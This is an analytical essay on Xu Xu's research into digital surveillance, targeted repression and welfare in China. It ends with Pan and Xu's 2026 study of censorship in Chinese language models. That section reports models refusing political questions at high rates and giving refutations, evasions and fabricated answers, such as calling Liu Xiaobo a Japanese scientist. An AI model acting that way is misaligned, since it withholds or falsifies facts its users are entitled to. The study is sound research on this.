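# Xu Xu's research on digital surveillance, authoritarian control and censorship in Chinese language models

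## Xu Xu's career and theory of surveillance

Xu Xu is a political scientist at Princeton University who studies how authoritarian governments, above all China's, use digital technology to watch citizens and control what they know. Much of his work starts from the question of what a dictatorship does differently once it can tell which citizens oppose it. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu argues that it arrests more of its opponents and provides less of the welfare and public services that used to keep everyone else quiet.

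Rulers use AI such as facial recognition and automated text analysis to find opponents, and the Chinese police have been building AI into the Golden Shield Project, the digital surveillance system they have developed in phases since 1998. Xu's theory of what rulers do with better information is therefore partly about how they will use this kind of AI. More recently, Xu has studied AI products themselves. Pan and Xu (2026) found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that models built in China refuse political questions far more often than models built elsewhere.

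### Career and research

Xu wrote *To Repress or to Co-opt?* as a doctoral candidate at Pennsylvania State University, where he received his PhD in 2019. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford in 2020 and 2021, then moved to Princeton, where he was an assistant professor of politics and international affairs as of January 2026. The *American Journal of Political Science* printed the article in April 2021, and Princeton's record lists 159 citations for it. Xu has also been writing a book, *Authoritarian Control in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, named after the article's subtitle. It was still in progress in November 2023, according to the announcement of his talk that year, *How Digital Surveillance Justifies Massive Lockdowns in China During COVID-19*.

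His frequent co-authors include Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication, and Yiqing Xu, a political scientist, both at Stanford. In *Disguised Repression* (2026), the three examine why governments charge critics with crimes like tax evasion instead of political crimes. They argue that a nonpolitical charge damages the critic's moral standing, so fewer people rally to the critic's side.

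The three also worked with Yingdan Lu on propaganda. *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than five million videos from over 18,000 accounts tied to the Chinese state on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and finds that material often travels up from local offices to the centre. When a central account's video matched a local one, the local account had posted it first in 55% of cases, according to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

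### Basic concepts

Dictators deal with potential opponents in two general ways, repression and co-optation. Pan and colleagues define repression as the state using or threatening physical or psychological sanctions in response to a challenge. Co-optation means giving people benefits in exchange for political support, or at least for staying out of politics.

Repression and co-optation can each be broad or narrow, and the theory depends on the difference. Targeted repression means detaining, harassing or monitoring particular people the state has identified as opponents. Indiscriminate repression falls on a whole population or group. Nonexclusive co-optation means buying support with benefits open to everyone, such as welfare and public services. Targeted co-optation would be a payment or a job for one person.

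To target opponents, a ruler has to know who they are, but citizens who expect punishment for disliking the government will pretend to like it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and Xu calls the ruler's resulting inability to identify opponents the vertical information problem. In the horizontal version of the problem, dissenters cannot see each other's views either, so each may wrongly think they are alone and decide not to protest. Xu's article is about the vertical problem. Earlier research on information in dictatorships mostly concerned the horizontal one, and it gave people some reason to hope that the internet would help protesters find each other.

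Delegated censorship is censorship that the state requires and companies carry out. Taiyi Sun and Quansheng Zhao studied it in *Delegated Censorship* by running their own online political publication and recording which articles disappeared. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Pan and Xu's 2026 study connects delegated censorship to these models, since Chinese rules make the companies that build them responsible for the models' political output.

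### The theory step by step

Xu begins with a ruler who wants to stop protests before they start. Even a protest with no chance of toppling the government causes disorder, which hurts the economy that provides the ruling group's income.

Among potential protesters, radicals strongly oppose the regime and are the most likely to organise a protest. Moderates are also unhappy, but less so, and there are usually many more of them. A successful protest needs radicals to start it and moderates to make it large, so a ruler can prevent one by removing the radicals or satisfying the moderates.

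Xu considers why a regime would not simply repress everyone or pay off the radicals. Large-scale indiscriminate repression can bring foreign sanctions, lower economic output, split the ruling elite and provoke the uprising it was meant to prevent. A regime close to collapse may try it anyway, but it is a poor way to run a stable country for decades.

Paying off radicals one by one is expensive, often much more so than imprisoning them, and may make the neighbours who get nothing angrier. Both sides also face a commitment problem, since the ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed and the radical can take the money and organise later. Rulers therefore ordinarily rely on targeted repression and nonexclusive co-optation.

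Whether the ruler prefers arrests or welfare depends on what he knows. If he knows roughly which region or occupation is unhappy but cannot tell its radicals from its moderates, arrests would mostly hit the wrong people. Welfare works better in this case because he can give it to everybody without knowing who is who. The moderates can be won over at little expense, and the radicals, though still hostile, have nobody to protest with.

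Digital surveillance changes what he knows. People now leave records of what they write and where they go, and software can search those records for likely organisers. Once the chance of finding a radical is high enough, it becomes cheaper to arrest the radicals than to keep all the moderates content. Xu draws two predictions from this:

- Government digital surveillance increases targeted, preventive repression.
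- Government digital surveillance decreases nonexclusive co-optation.

Xu tested both on data from Chinese counties and found support for them, though more clearly for the first.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that protest needs radicals and moderates together. If moderates could organise without leaders, arresting the leaders would achieve little, and the ruler would have to keep paying for welfare. Social media makes this a real worry, because the same technology that exposes organisers also makes it easier to protest without them. Xu holds internet access fixed and considers only what happens when surveillance improves. This is a fair way to isolate one effect, but it means the theory cannot be used to determine which effect is larger when internet access and surveillance grow together.

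Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on resource rents, such as oil income. A government with plenty of oil money can afford to buy off whomever it likes, so it faces less of a trade-off. Within those limits, Xu thinks the theory applies to most dictatorships today, including ones that hold elections.

His example of an electoral autocracy is Venezuela. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and it spread the list through the bureaucracy with a simple computer program called Maisanta. After the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that governments punish opponents once they have their names. But it is an odd fit for the theory as a whole, because Venezuela is an oil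 state and the case doesn't show whether spending on everyone else fell.

### A worked illustration

Xu makes the argument without a formal model, so the numbers in this example are invented. In a hypothetical town, enough welfare to keep the moderates at home costs 500. The alternative is to catch the town's ten radicals, at 20 per arrest. The police make mistakes, so only a share *p* of their arrests catch a radical. Catching all ten therefore takes 10/*p* arrests, which cost 200/*p*. Arrests are cheaper than welfare when 200/*p* is below 500, which means *p* is above 0.4.

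| Share of arrests that hit a radical (*p*) | Arrests needed | Cost of arrests | Cheaper tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,000 | Welfare |
| 0.25 | 40 | 800 | Welfare |
| 0.4 | 25 | 500 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | Arrests |
| 1.0 | 10 | 200 | Arrests |

In this example, only the quality of the ruler's information changes between the first row and the last, not his cruelty. Early improvements save him the most. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the cost of arrests by 1,000, while going from 0.5 to 1.0 cuts it by 200. A fairly crude surveillance system could therefore matter a lot in a place where the police used to know almost nothing.

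Adding backlash makes the example a bit more realistic. Suppose every wrongful arrest angers friends and relatives, and calming them costs another 10. The total cost of arrests becomes 300/*p* − 100, and the threshold above which arrests are cheaper moves to *p* = 0.5.

The example also helps explain why Xu concludes that better-informed dictators make citizens worse off. At *p* = 0.5, the ruler saves 100 by switching to arrests, and the town loses welfare worth 500. Most of that loss falls on moderates, who were not arrested and may never have planned to protest. The switch is all-or-nothing because of the example's simplified numbers. Real governments use welfare and arrests together, and Xu predicts a shift in the balance between them.

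### Would better information lead to concessions instead?

Some political scientists expected better information to make dictators more responsive, leading to more policy concessions and perhaps more welfare. A ruler who learns that people are furious about pollution, for example, may do best to clean up the air. Seva Gunitsky argued in *Corrupting the Cyber-Commons* (2015) that autocrats had moved beyond suppressing social media and were using it for their own purposes, including learning with little effort what people really think. Michael Miller made a related argument the same year about multiparty elections, which let citizens signal dissatisfaction.

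Xu accepts that the Chinese government may use what it learns to adjust policy, but this does not stop it from using the same system to identify opponents. He points out that if surveillance mainly informs policy, welfare spending should rise where unrest is likely, whereas if it mainly identifies individuals, repression should rise and redistribution should fall. He adds that elections give a ruler much less precise information than a politically free society would, and that China, Saudi Arabia and North Korea do not hold multiparty elections.

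It seems to me<br>

 that the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of information. An election result or a survey of online opinion shows how many people are angry and what about, which helps a ruler choose policies but gives the police no names. A database of individuals does give them names. So Gunitsky and Miller could be right about the first kind and Xu about the second, and the effect of any real system would depend on which kind it mostly collects.

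### Acting on the information, and hiding from it

Xu expects digital surveillance to reduce a dictator's reliance on human agents, but Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, stresses how much surveillance still depends on them. In the summary of Zhang's argument by the university's Population Studies and Training Center (2026), local police and neighbourhood workers have to act on what the cameras and software find, and they often lack the motivation or capacity to do so. Zhang argues that the Chinese government has solved this problem by watching its own agents as well as the public. If Zhang is right, Xu's theory needs to add that surveillance makes arrests the cheaper tool only where the ruler can also get the police to do their jobs.

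Xu himself raises a harder difficulty: preventive arrests may teach citizens to hide their views better, which would worsen the information problem in the long run. In the toy town, surveillance might raise *p* to 0.5 and make arrests the better choice. But once the remaining radicals learned to keep quiet online, *p* would fall back below 0.4 and welfare would be the better choice again.

Xu replies that rulers have a reason to keep repression mild and hidden, and to leave people unsure whom it targets. They can publicise a few cases as a deterrent and conceal the rest, since admitting to many arrests would also reveal how many opponents they have. This is plausible for unknown activists, but less so for a famous critic, whose disappearance people would notice.

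*Disguised Repression* describes how a ruler can punish well-known dissidents by charging them with nonpolitical crimes. In a 2022 survey experiment with 1,065 people in China, Pan and colleagues found that a nonpolitical charge made respondents less willing to dissent on the accused person's behalf and more supportive of the punishment. They also found that in a 2013 crackdown on online critics, those with larger followings were more likely to face nonpolitical charges. But critics of the government in the experiment censored themselves more when they saw a dissident charged this way. The tactic may therefore calm the public but also lead other opponents to hide their views, which is inconvenient for the ruler.

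## Evidence from Chinese counties and from surveys of citizens

Xu could test his theory on China's roughly 3,000 counties because the police built the Golden Shield Project in some counties before others. The average county has about 500,000 residents, and its leaders are responsible for local policing and welfare. They need to keep order to be promoted. Xu therefore treats each county as a small dictatorship with a limited budget.

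### The Golden Shield Project

China's Ministry of Public Security started the project, and the central government began funding it in 2001. The first phase gave local police a database of residents with each person's photo, ID number, address and household. The police could connect this database to a list of people they considered a threat to stability, and to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If a petitioner on the list booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Other software searched websites for signs of unrest, and the police could match IP addresses to the population database to identify who wrote a post.

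The 3111 Initiative, the second phase, added street cameras in pilot counties. About 50 counties had working systems in 2008, about 130 more in 2010 and another 470 in 2012. The authorities spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of the country. Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots. This matters because if the counties with the most unrest had received cameras first, more arrests there would be weak evidence that the cameras had an effect.

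### How the comparison works

Simply comparing counties with and without the system would be misleading, since they may differ in many other ways. Xu uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security spending rises from 100 to 150 in counties that got the system and from 80 to 120 in counties that did not. The estimated effect is:

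(150 − 100) − (120 − 80) = 10

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and any national trend that affects both equally. Xu does the same thing with a regression:

outcome = county effect + year effect + β × (system in place) + controls + error

Here β is the effect of surveillance. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed similarly before the system was built, and in Xu's data the groups roughly did.

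Xu assembled one dataset for each phase. The spending data cover the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007, and Xu measures repression by what a county spends on police, prosecutors and courts. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield Project, so a rise in local security spending does not just reflect the cost of the new system. Xu used awards to identify which counties had the system. In 2006 the ministry honoured about 40 police bureaus at the prefecture level, one tier above the counties, for their work in completing the first phase. Xu treats the counties under them as having a finished system after 2005 and compares them with counties in the other 280 or so prefectures.

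The detention data come from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that keeps a database of political prisoners. Xu used 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017, 82% of which involved political offences such as speech, association and spreading information. The average county had about 1.5 detentions over the 12 years, but one had 256.

### More police money and more political prisoners

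Xu estimates that counties with a completed first-phase system spent 11.6% more on security than they otherwise would have. But counties that already spent heavily on police might have built the system sooner. Xu therefore ran a second model that controls for the previous year's spending, and the estimate fell to 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds, which is valid if one of the two models is correct.

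The lower figure of 3.6% is only the initial effect. In that model, about three quarters of one year's spending carries over to the next, so the effect would grow to around 6% in the second year. Xu also reweighted the comparison counties so that their earlier spending followed the same path as the surveillance counties' spending, and got 6.9%. About 6% or 7% therefore seems a reasonable best guess.

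For the 3111 Initiative, the outcome is the number of political prisoners per county per year:

| Outcome | Difference-in-differences | Controlling for the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending, first phase | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Political prisoners, 3111 Initiative | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| Political prisoners, without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing | +0.109 | +0.042 |

The average was 0.13 prisoners per county-year, and Xu says the number almost doubled in pilot counties. An increase of 0.095 is 73% of that average, so "almost doubled" is a slight overstatement. Across 660 pilot counties, the increase comes to about 63 extra detentions a year. This is a small number for a country of China's size, though the database can only include cases that human rights groups and others heard about.

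### Slower growth in welfare

Xu's second prediction was that nonexclusive co-optation would fall. Relative to the comparison counties, security spending in surveillance counties rose by 28.8 million yuan after the first phase, while welfare spending fell by 30.7 million and agriculture spending by 9.9 million. Education spending also fell by 4.3 million in relative terms, but that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Welfare spending still grew in surveillance counties, only more slowly, and neither agriculture nor education spending was cut in absolute terms.

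This could happen simply because Xu's regressions hold a county's total spending constant, so a county that spends more on police has to spend less on something else, whatever its leaders know about radicals and moderates. Xu replies that the decreases would then match the increase, but spending on welfare, education and agriculture together falls by about 60% more than security spending rises.

I think this reply is weak because the estimates are too imprecise. The losses exceed the gain by about 16 million yuan, and the standard error on welfare alone is nearly 12 million. If the excess is real, the money must have gone to a category Xu does not list, because total spending is held constant. That would be consistent with his remark that officials who save on redistribution can pay for big development projects, which help their careers.

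The evidence from the 3111 Initiative is more mixed. Xu looked at eight measures of public goods, and four barely changed: welfare centres, welfare beds, primary school students and middle school students. Hospital beds fell by 2.4% relative to other counties, grain output by 4.7%, oil crops by 10.8% and cotton by 12.1%, although the cotton result is only weakly significant.

Crop output is an indirect measure of what a government gives its citizens. Xu uses it because county governments have to support farming, but harvests also depend on weather, prices and the loss of farmland to development. The yearbooks behind these measures also leave out city districts, which make up more than a third of county-level units and probably have many of the street cameras. The evidence for more repression is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for less co-optation.

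### Other explanations for the county results

The spending data end in 2007, two years after the first phase was complete. Much of the gap in security spending opened in 2007, so the result depends heavily on one or two annual budgets. Xu's estimate could also be too large because a police bureau that wins a national award may have an unusually ambitious chief, who might have obtained more money even without the new databases. But the comparison prefectures finished their own systems after 2005, and any that did so by 2007 would make the estimate too small.

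Police budgets also pay for fighting crime, and surveillance seems to help with that. Ma, Mingzhi Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost at about $5,922 per crime prevented and linked more cameras to higher satisfaction with the government.

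Xu answers that Chinese police are better trained and equipped to control protests than to solve crimes, and that the detention data support the same conclusion as the budgets. The detention data are the stronger reply, since people jailed for political speech are not ordinary criminals. But the data cover a different phase and mostly later years, so they cannot show what the extra police money in 2006 and 2007 paid for.

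Another possibility is that officials with more information began to treat milder critics as radicals. Xu therefore removed the arrests related to internet activity, about 10.6% of the total, and the effect remained. This rules out the possibility that the effect came only from arrests over internet activity, but officials could also have begun to treat milder critics they noticed offline as radicals.

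By 2017 the gap in prisoners between pilot and nonpilot counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide, but says the data cannot distinguish between the two. A more mundane explanation is that the nonpilot counties had also installed cameras by then, which would close the gap even if surveillance still worked just as well. The pilots were meant to demonstrate cameras to other counties, and the ministry ran other camera programmes, including one for rural areas.

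Xu's data also do not show whether the arrests prevented protests. The 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* found no reliable effect of camera density alone on the number of protests in a city.

#### Bias in staggered designs

Since Xu published the article, statisticians have raised a problem with designs in which places adopt a policy at different times, as the 3111 counties did. The standard regression partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for late adopters. If the policy's effect on early adopters is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimated effect on late adopters. In extreme cases, the overall estimate can be negative even when every true effect is positive.

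*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 49 political science studies with six newer methods that avoid this. Only three studies had a result that changed sign under any of the new methods. The larger problem was that many studies had too little data to rule out modest violations of parallel trends. Yiqing Xu is one of the paper's four authors, but the 49 studies do not include Xu Xu's county article. There appears to be no published reanalysis of that article with these methods, although its data are in a public archive.

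There are reasons to expect the prisoner result to hold despite the pilots' different starting dates. Around 2,200 counties never joined the pilot, so most of the comparisons are between pilots and counties outside the programme. Xu also plotted the 2012 wave against those counties alone, and the two groups followed almost identical trends before 2012 and diverged afterwards. The spending result has a single starting date, so it avoids the problem. Both results still depend on the assumption of parallel trends.

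### Social credit and what people know about it

Surveys find that almost 80% of people in China support the social credit system, a set of programmes that record conduct and reward or punish people for it, even though surveillance may bring more arrests and slower growth in welfare. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found the strongest approval among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, although the latter group might be expected to worry most about privacy.

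China's social credit system is less unified than its reputation suggests. China's cabinet published a national plan in 2014, and 43 city governments were running pilots by 2018, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Most pilots share data between agencies rather than watch people in real time. Cities keep "redlists" of people to reward and blacklists of people to punish, and a blacklisted person may lose access to trains, loans, good schools or government jobs. At least ten local governments' systems include rules for punishing petitioners and protesters.

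Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, argue that people support social credit partly because they do not know about this political use. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three universities and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of three information conditions:

- Social order: for example, the system punishes a drunk driver who caused an accident.
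- Repression: for example, the system punishes a citizen who criticised the government.
- Both kinds of information together.

Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, which left it well above the middle of the scale. Information about social order made no difference, perhaps because the students had already heard it many times. Learning about repression lowered support more among students who got their information about the system only from state media. SCCEI reports that this may be because they were more shocked by what they learned.

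The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state outlets. Only 2.8% were negative, and one contained a sentence about possible political repression. In a separate online survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. The survey cannot show that state media increased their support, since people who already like the government may prefer state media. The experiment is better evidence that information affects opinions, though it measured them only immediately afterwards.

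In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Ping Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) report a later survey experiment with 1,600 people in China. Western-style framing lowered support when participants were told that the system monitors social behaviour, but not when told that it monitors financial behaviour. People may see a blacklist for unpaid debts as ordinary credit scoring, and so find less to object to even when it is described critically.

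In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two online experiments with 1,049 and 1,084 people and asked about four surveillance tools. On a four-point scale, support averaged about 3.3 for cameras in public and residential areas, 2.7 for tracking a phone's location and 2.2 for monitoring what people do on their phones. Telling participants that the state uses surveillance against dissidents lowered support for public cameras by 0.11 points and for phone monitoring by 0.18.

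These results support the finding by Xu and colleagues that knowledge of repression reduces approval, but they suggest that repression is not people's main concern. The difference between a street camera and a monitored phone is more than one point, several times the effect of learning about repression. Chen and Zhan based their scenarios on incidents that state media had reported, such as officials using COVID-19 health codes to stop people from withdrawing their savings. So Chinese media sometimes cover abuses of surveillance, even if they almost never connect social credit to repression.

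### Human informers and digital surveillance

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, and many people hated it. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu argues that digital surveillance can grow much larger with less resistance because it does not require friends and neighbours to betray each other.

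Xu tested this in March 2019 with 539 students at two universities, using paper questionnaires so that the students would not worry about online monitoring. The participants read a story about students who consider petitioning the Ministry of Education because their university forces them out of a new dormitory into a worse one and refuses to refund the difference. Xu then told some participants that the university used student informers, told others that it monitored students digitally, and told a control group that it did not know who was taking part. The main analysis uses the 353 participants who answered the same questions before and after receiving this information.

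| Outcome | Human informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | −1.4 | No significant change |
| Expected share of students joining the protest | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

On average, the students expected 43.7% of their dormitory to take part, so both kinds of surveillance cut expected turnout by more than a third. Xu's further analysis suggests that surveillance discouraged students mainly by making them think others would stay home, and that lower trust had little effect. In this case, digital surveillance worsened the horizontal information problem but did fairly little damage to the authority's reputation.

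The comparison is imperfect because the informer scenario emphasised betrayal and the trading of secrets for personal gain, and students may have been reacting partly to that description. Xu considers both essential to informing, which is reasonable for the Stasi but less so for other human agents. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes agents who reassure unhappy residents as well as warning them. Having more of these agents, unlike having more cameras, made complaints less likely to turn into unrest.

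To check his findings outside the campus, Xu used a national survey that was under way when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. Online censorship rose about tenfold after the explosions. Internet users interviewed just afterwards had less confidence that they could criticise or petition the government, while their trust in other people did not change significantly. Approval of the government also fell, which Xu attributes to the accident itself. Confidence in free speech and petitioning fell more in provinces with more 3111 counties, but approval did not fall more there. This gives some support to Xu's reading, although it is a little convenient to blame the accident for one result and surveillance for the others.

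Xu and his co-authors also ran a survey experiment on surveillance during COVID-19 lockdowns. They found that surveillance increased support for lockdowns by making people more likely to believe they had been close to an infected person, but it could not justify crackdowns on protests.

### How far to trust the surveys

Xu argues that students are a hard test because they are unusually likely to protest, so anything that deters them should deter other people even more. I am not sure this follows, because a student with a good career ahead may have more to lose from a demerit on their record than a retired worker with an unpaid pension. The dormitory dispute is also hypothetical, and someone who would stay home over a refund might still march over something more serious. Chen and Zhan's online samples were broader but also mostly young.

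A more basic problem is that citizens who hide their views from the government may also hide them from a researcher, so the 7.5 out of 10 may be too high. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups more reliable, since students in every group have a similar reason to be careful. But students who have just read that the system punishes critics have an extra reason not to criticise it, so the true drop in support could be larger than 12%.

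Other research also finds more doubt than the averages suggest. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, Kostka (2023) surveyed people in China, Germany, the UK and the US and found a small but significant group sceptical of technologies such as facial recognition and social credit. In long interviews by Ollier-Malaterre, many Chinese participants called digital surveillance indispensable but also described misgivings about it and the mental tactics they used to distance themselves from it.

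## The 2026 study of censorship in Chinese language models

Xu and his co-authors found that people approve of the social credit system partly because state media rarely mention its political uses. People now also look for such facts by asking chatbots, and Pan and Xu tested how much political information Chinese chatbots withhold. One of their 145 questions was about the social credit system.

### What the rules require

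The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other regulators on 10 July 2023. They took effect on 15 August. AI services have to uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". These terms are broad, so a company can't know in advance exactly which answers regulators will object to.

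The rules delegate censorship to model providers. A provider is legally responsible for what its model generates, as if it had produced the content itself. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It also has to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment, and their providers have to file their algorithms with the CAC.

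The Interim Measures exempt models that a company or university develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so Pan and Xu's statement that all Chinese language models need government approval before release is too broad. The measures do cover public services that work through an API, the interface programmers use to send prompts to a model from their own software. Pan and Xu used APIs for their tests.

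### How the CAC enforces them

Companies completed filings for 238 generative AI services in 2024. The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that, as part of filing, officials test a model themselves before its release, and that the CAC's provincial offices often require better scores than the published guidelines do.

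Those guidelines are now a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Under its main provisions on political content, a developer should:

- write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95% of a sample of them;
- write at least 500 questions on permitted subjects, including China's history, culture and political system, and show that the model refuses no more than 5% of a sample;
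- keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week;
- reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The 5% limit stops companies from refusing every question about China just to be safe. Both sets of questions have to cover every language the service supports. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Baidu and DeepSeek, which make two of the models Pan and Xu tested, helped draft it.

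The CAC also checks companies after launch. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". In its report, which Pan and Xu quote, the CAC said that the companies BaiChuan and 360 had made changes: BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 improved how accurately it blocks politically sensitive content. The CAC's Shanghai office has carried out its own enforcement actions on generative AI, according to the end-of-2025 issue of *China TMT*, a legal newsletter from Bird & Bird.

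The rules have become somewhat stricter since. China punishes violations of the Interim Measures partly under its Cybersecurity Law, and an amendment raising that law's penalties took effect on 1 January 2026 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*). In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued separate rules for AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Those rules took effect on 15 July and include their own content requirements and safety assessments (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

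### The 145 questions and nine models

Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, a month before the government issued the Interim Measures. They took 74 from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. They took another 57 from Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and 14 from events that the government had censored on social media. Every question asks the model to "please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation.

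Thirty of the questions are about topics that Pan and Xu consider less sensitive, because the government allows public discussion of them or promotes its own account. Pan and Xu chose these by judgment and then checked that information about them was available on Baidu's censored search engine.

The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025. The American models were Llama2, Llama2-uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2025. Most models got all 145 questions in random order in each of 100 conversations, which gives 14,500 responses per model. Ernie Bot had fewer than 100 conversations at each setting and got only Chinese prompts, while the other eight models got prompts in both languages.

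Pan and Xu also varied the temperature of several models, a setting that controls how random the output is. This made little difference, and Ernie Bot's refusal rate stayed between 31.7% and 32%. A possible drawback of the design is that all 145 questions were asked in one conversation, so earlier questions may affect later answers. A model that has just refused a question about Tiananmen might be more likely to refuse the next one. Random ordering spreads this effect across the questions but does not remove it.

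They measured censorship in three ways:

- The refusal rate counts missing responses and short ones, of up to about 100 characters, that contain phrases like "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This method agreed with human and AI evaluations more than 90% of the time.
- Length is the number of characters the user sees.
- Complete inaccuracy means that a response lacks the key components of the correct answer. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The scoring agreed with human judgments 83% of the time.

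### Refusals and wrong answers

The table gives results for prompts in Chinese, using one temperature setting per model. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of the accuracy analysis because those models sometimes replied in English. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the inaccuracy rate is a share of all responses and that refusals do not count as inaccurate. Both assumptions fit Pan and Xu's description.

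| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 22.6% | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32.0% | 17.7% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Llama2 | 1.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8.0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 6% |

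The difference in refusals is very large, and even ChatGLM refused significantly more often than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues, including those involving Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then local protests and activism. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policies or historical events. The order was similar for the other Chinese models.

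This could worsen the horizontal information problem, since a user who cannot find out about past protests has less reason to think other people share their complaints. But most of the questions concern topics the government had already censored elsewhere, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how often a model would refuse an ordinary question about China.

The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. Pan and Xu write in their supplement that Chinese models are significantly more inaccurate than GPT-3.5, but their regression table supports this for only two of the four. Ernie Bot's inaccuracy rate was about 11.5 points higher and DeepSeek's 15 to 16 points higher. BaiChuan's was 2.2 points higher and ChatGLM's 2.5, with a standard error of 3.4, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Both models also gave completely inaccurate answers less often than GPT-4.

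BaiChuan's low rate is misleading, though, because it refused 60% of the questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. About 21% of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate, roughly three times GPT-3.5's share. ChatGLM is the only Chinese model that looks about as accurate as the American ones on both measures. The scoring differed from human judgments 17% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

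Pan and Xu found three patterns among the completely inaccurate responses:

- In a refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China showed he was one, and added that everyone should obey the law and safeguard social stability.
- In an avoidance, it leaves out the important part. A model that got a question about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and explained that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.
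- In a fabrication, it makes something up. Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and whom the government imprisoned. One model described him as "a Japanese scientist" known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology, even though the question had called him a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The reply about Wei looks like the product of political training, but it seems unlikely that a company planned the one about Liu. Language models often invent facts about people they have little information on, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that this may explain some inaccurate responses. The missing information could be a result of censorship, but a refusal is stronger evidence that a company restricted the answer on purpose.

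Response length adds little to these results. BaiChuan's responses averaged 172 characters and GPT-4o's 965, but these averages include refusals, which are short. Without refusals, the Chinese models average about 360 characters and the non-Chinese models about 505. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, and without it the non-Chinese average falls to about 385.

### Does regulation explain the gap?

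The Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons other than the Interim Measures. They may have learned from different text, for instance. After decades of censorship, the Chinese internet contains little about protests, so a model trained mostly on it might know little about them.

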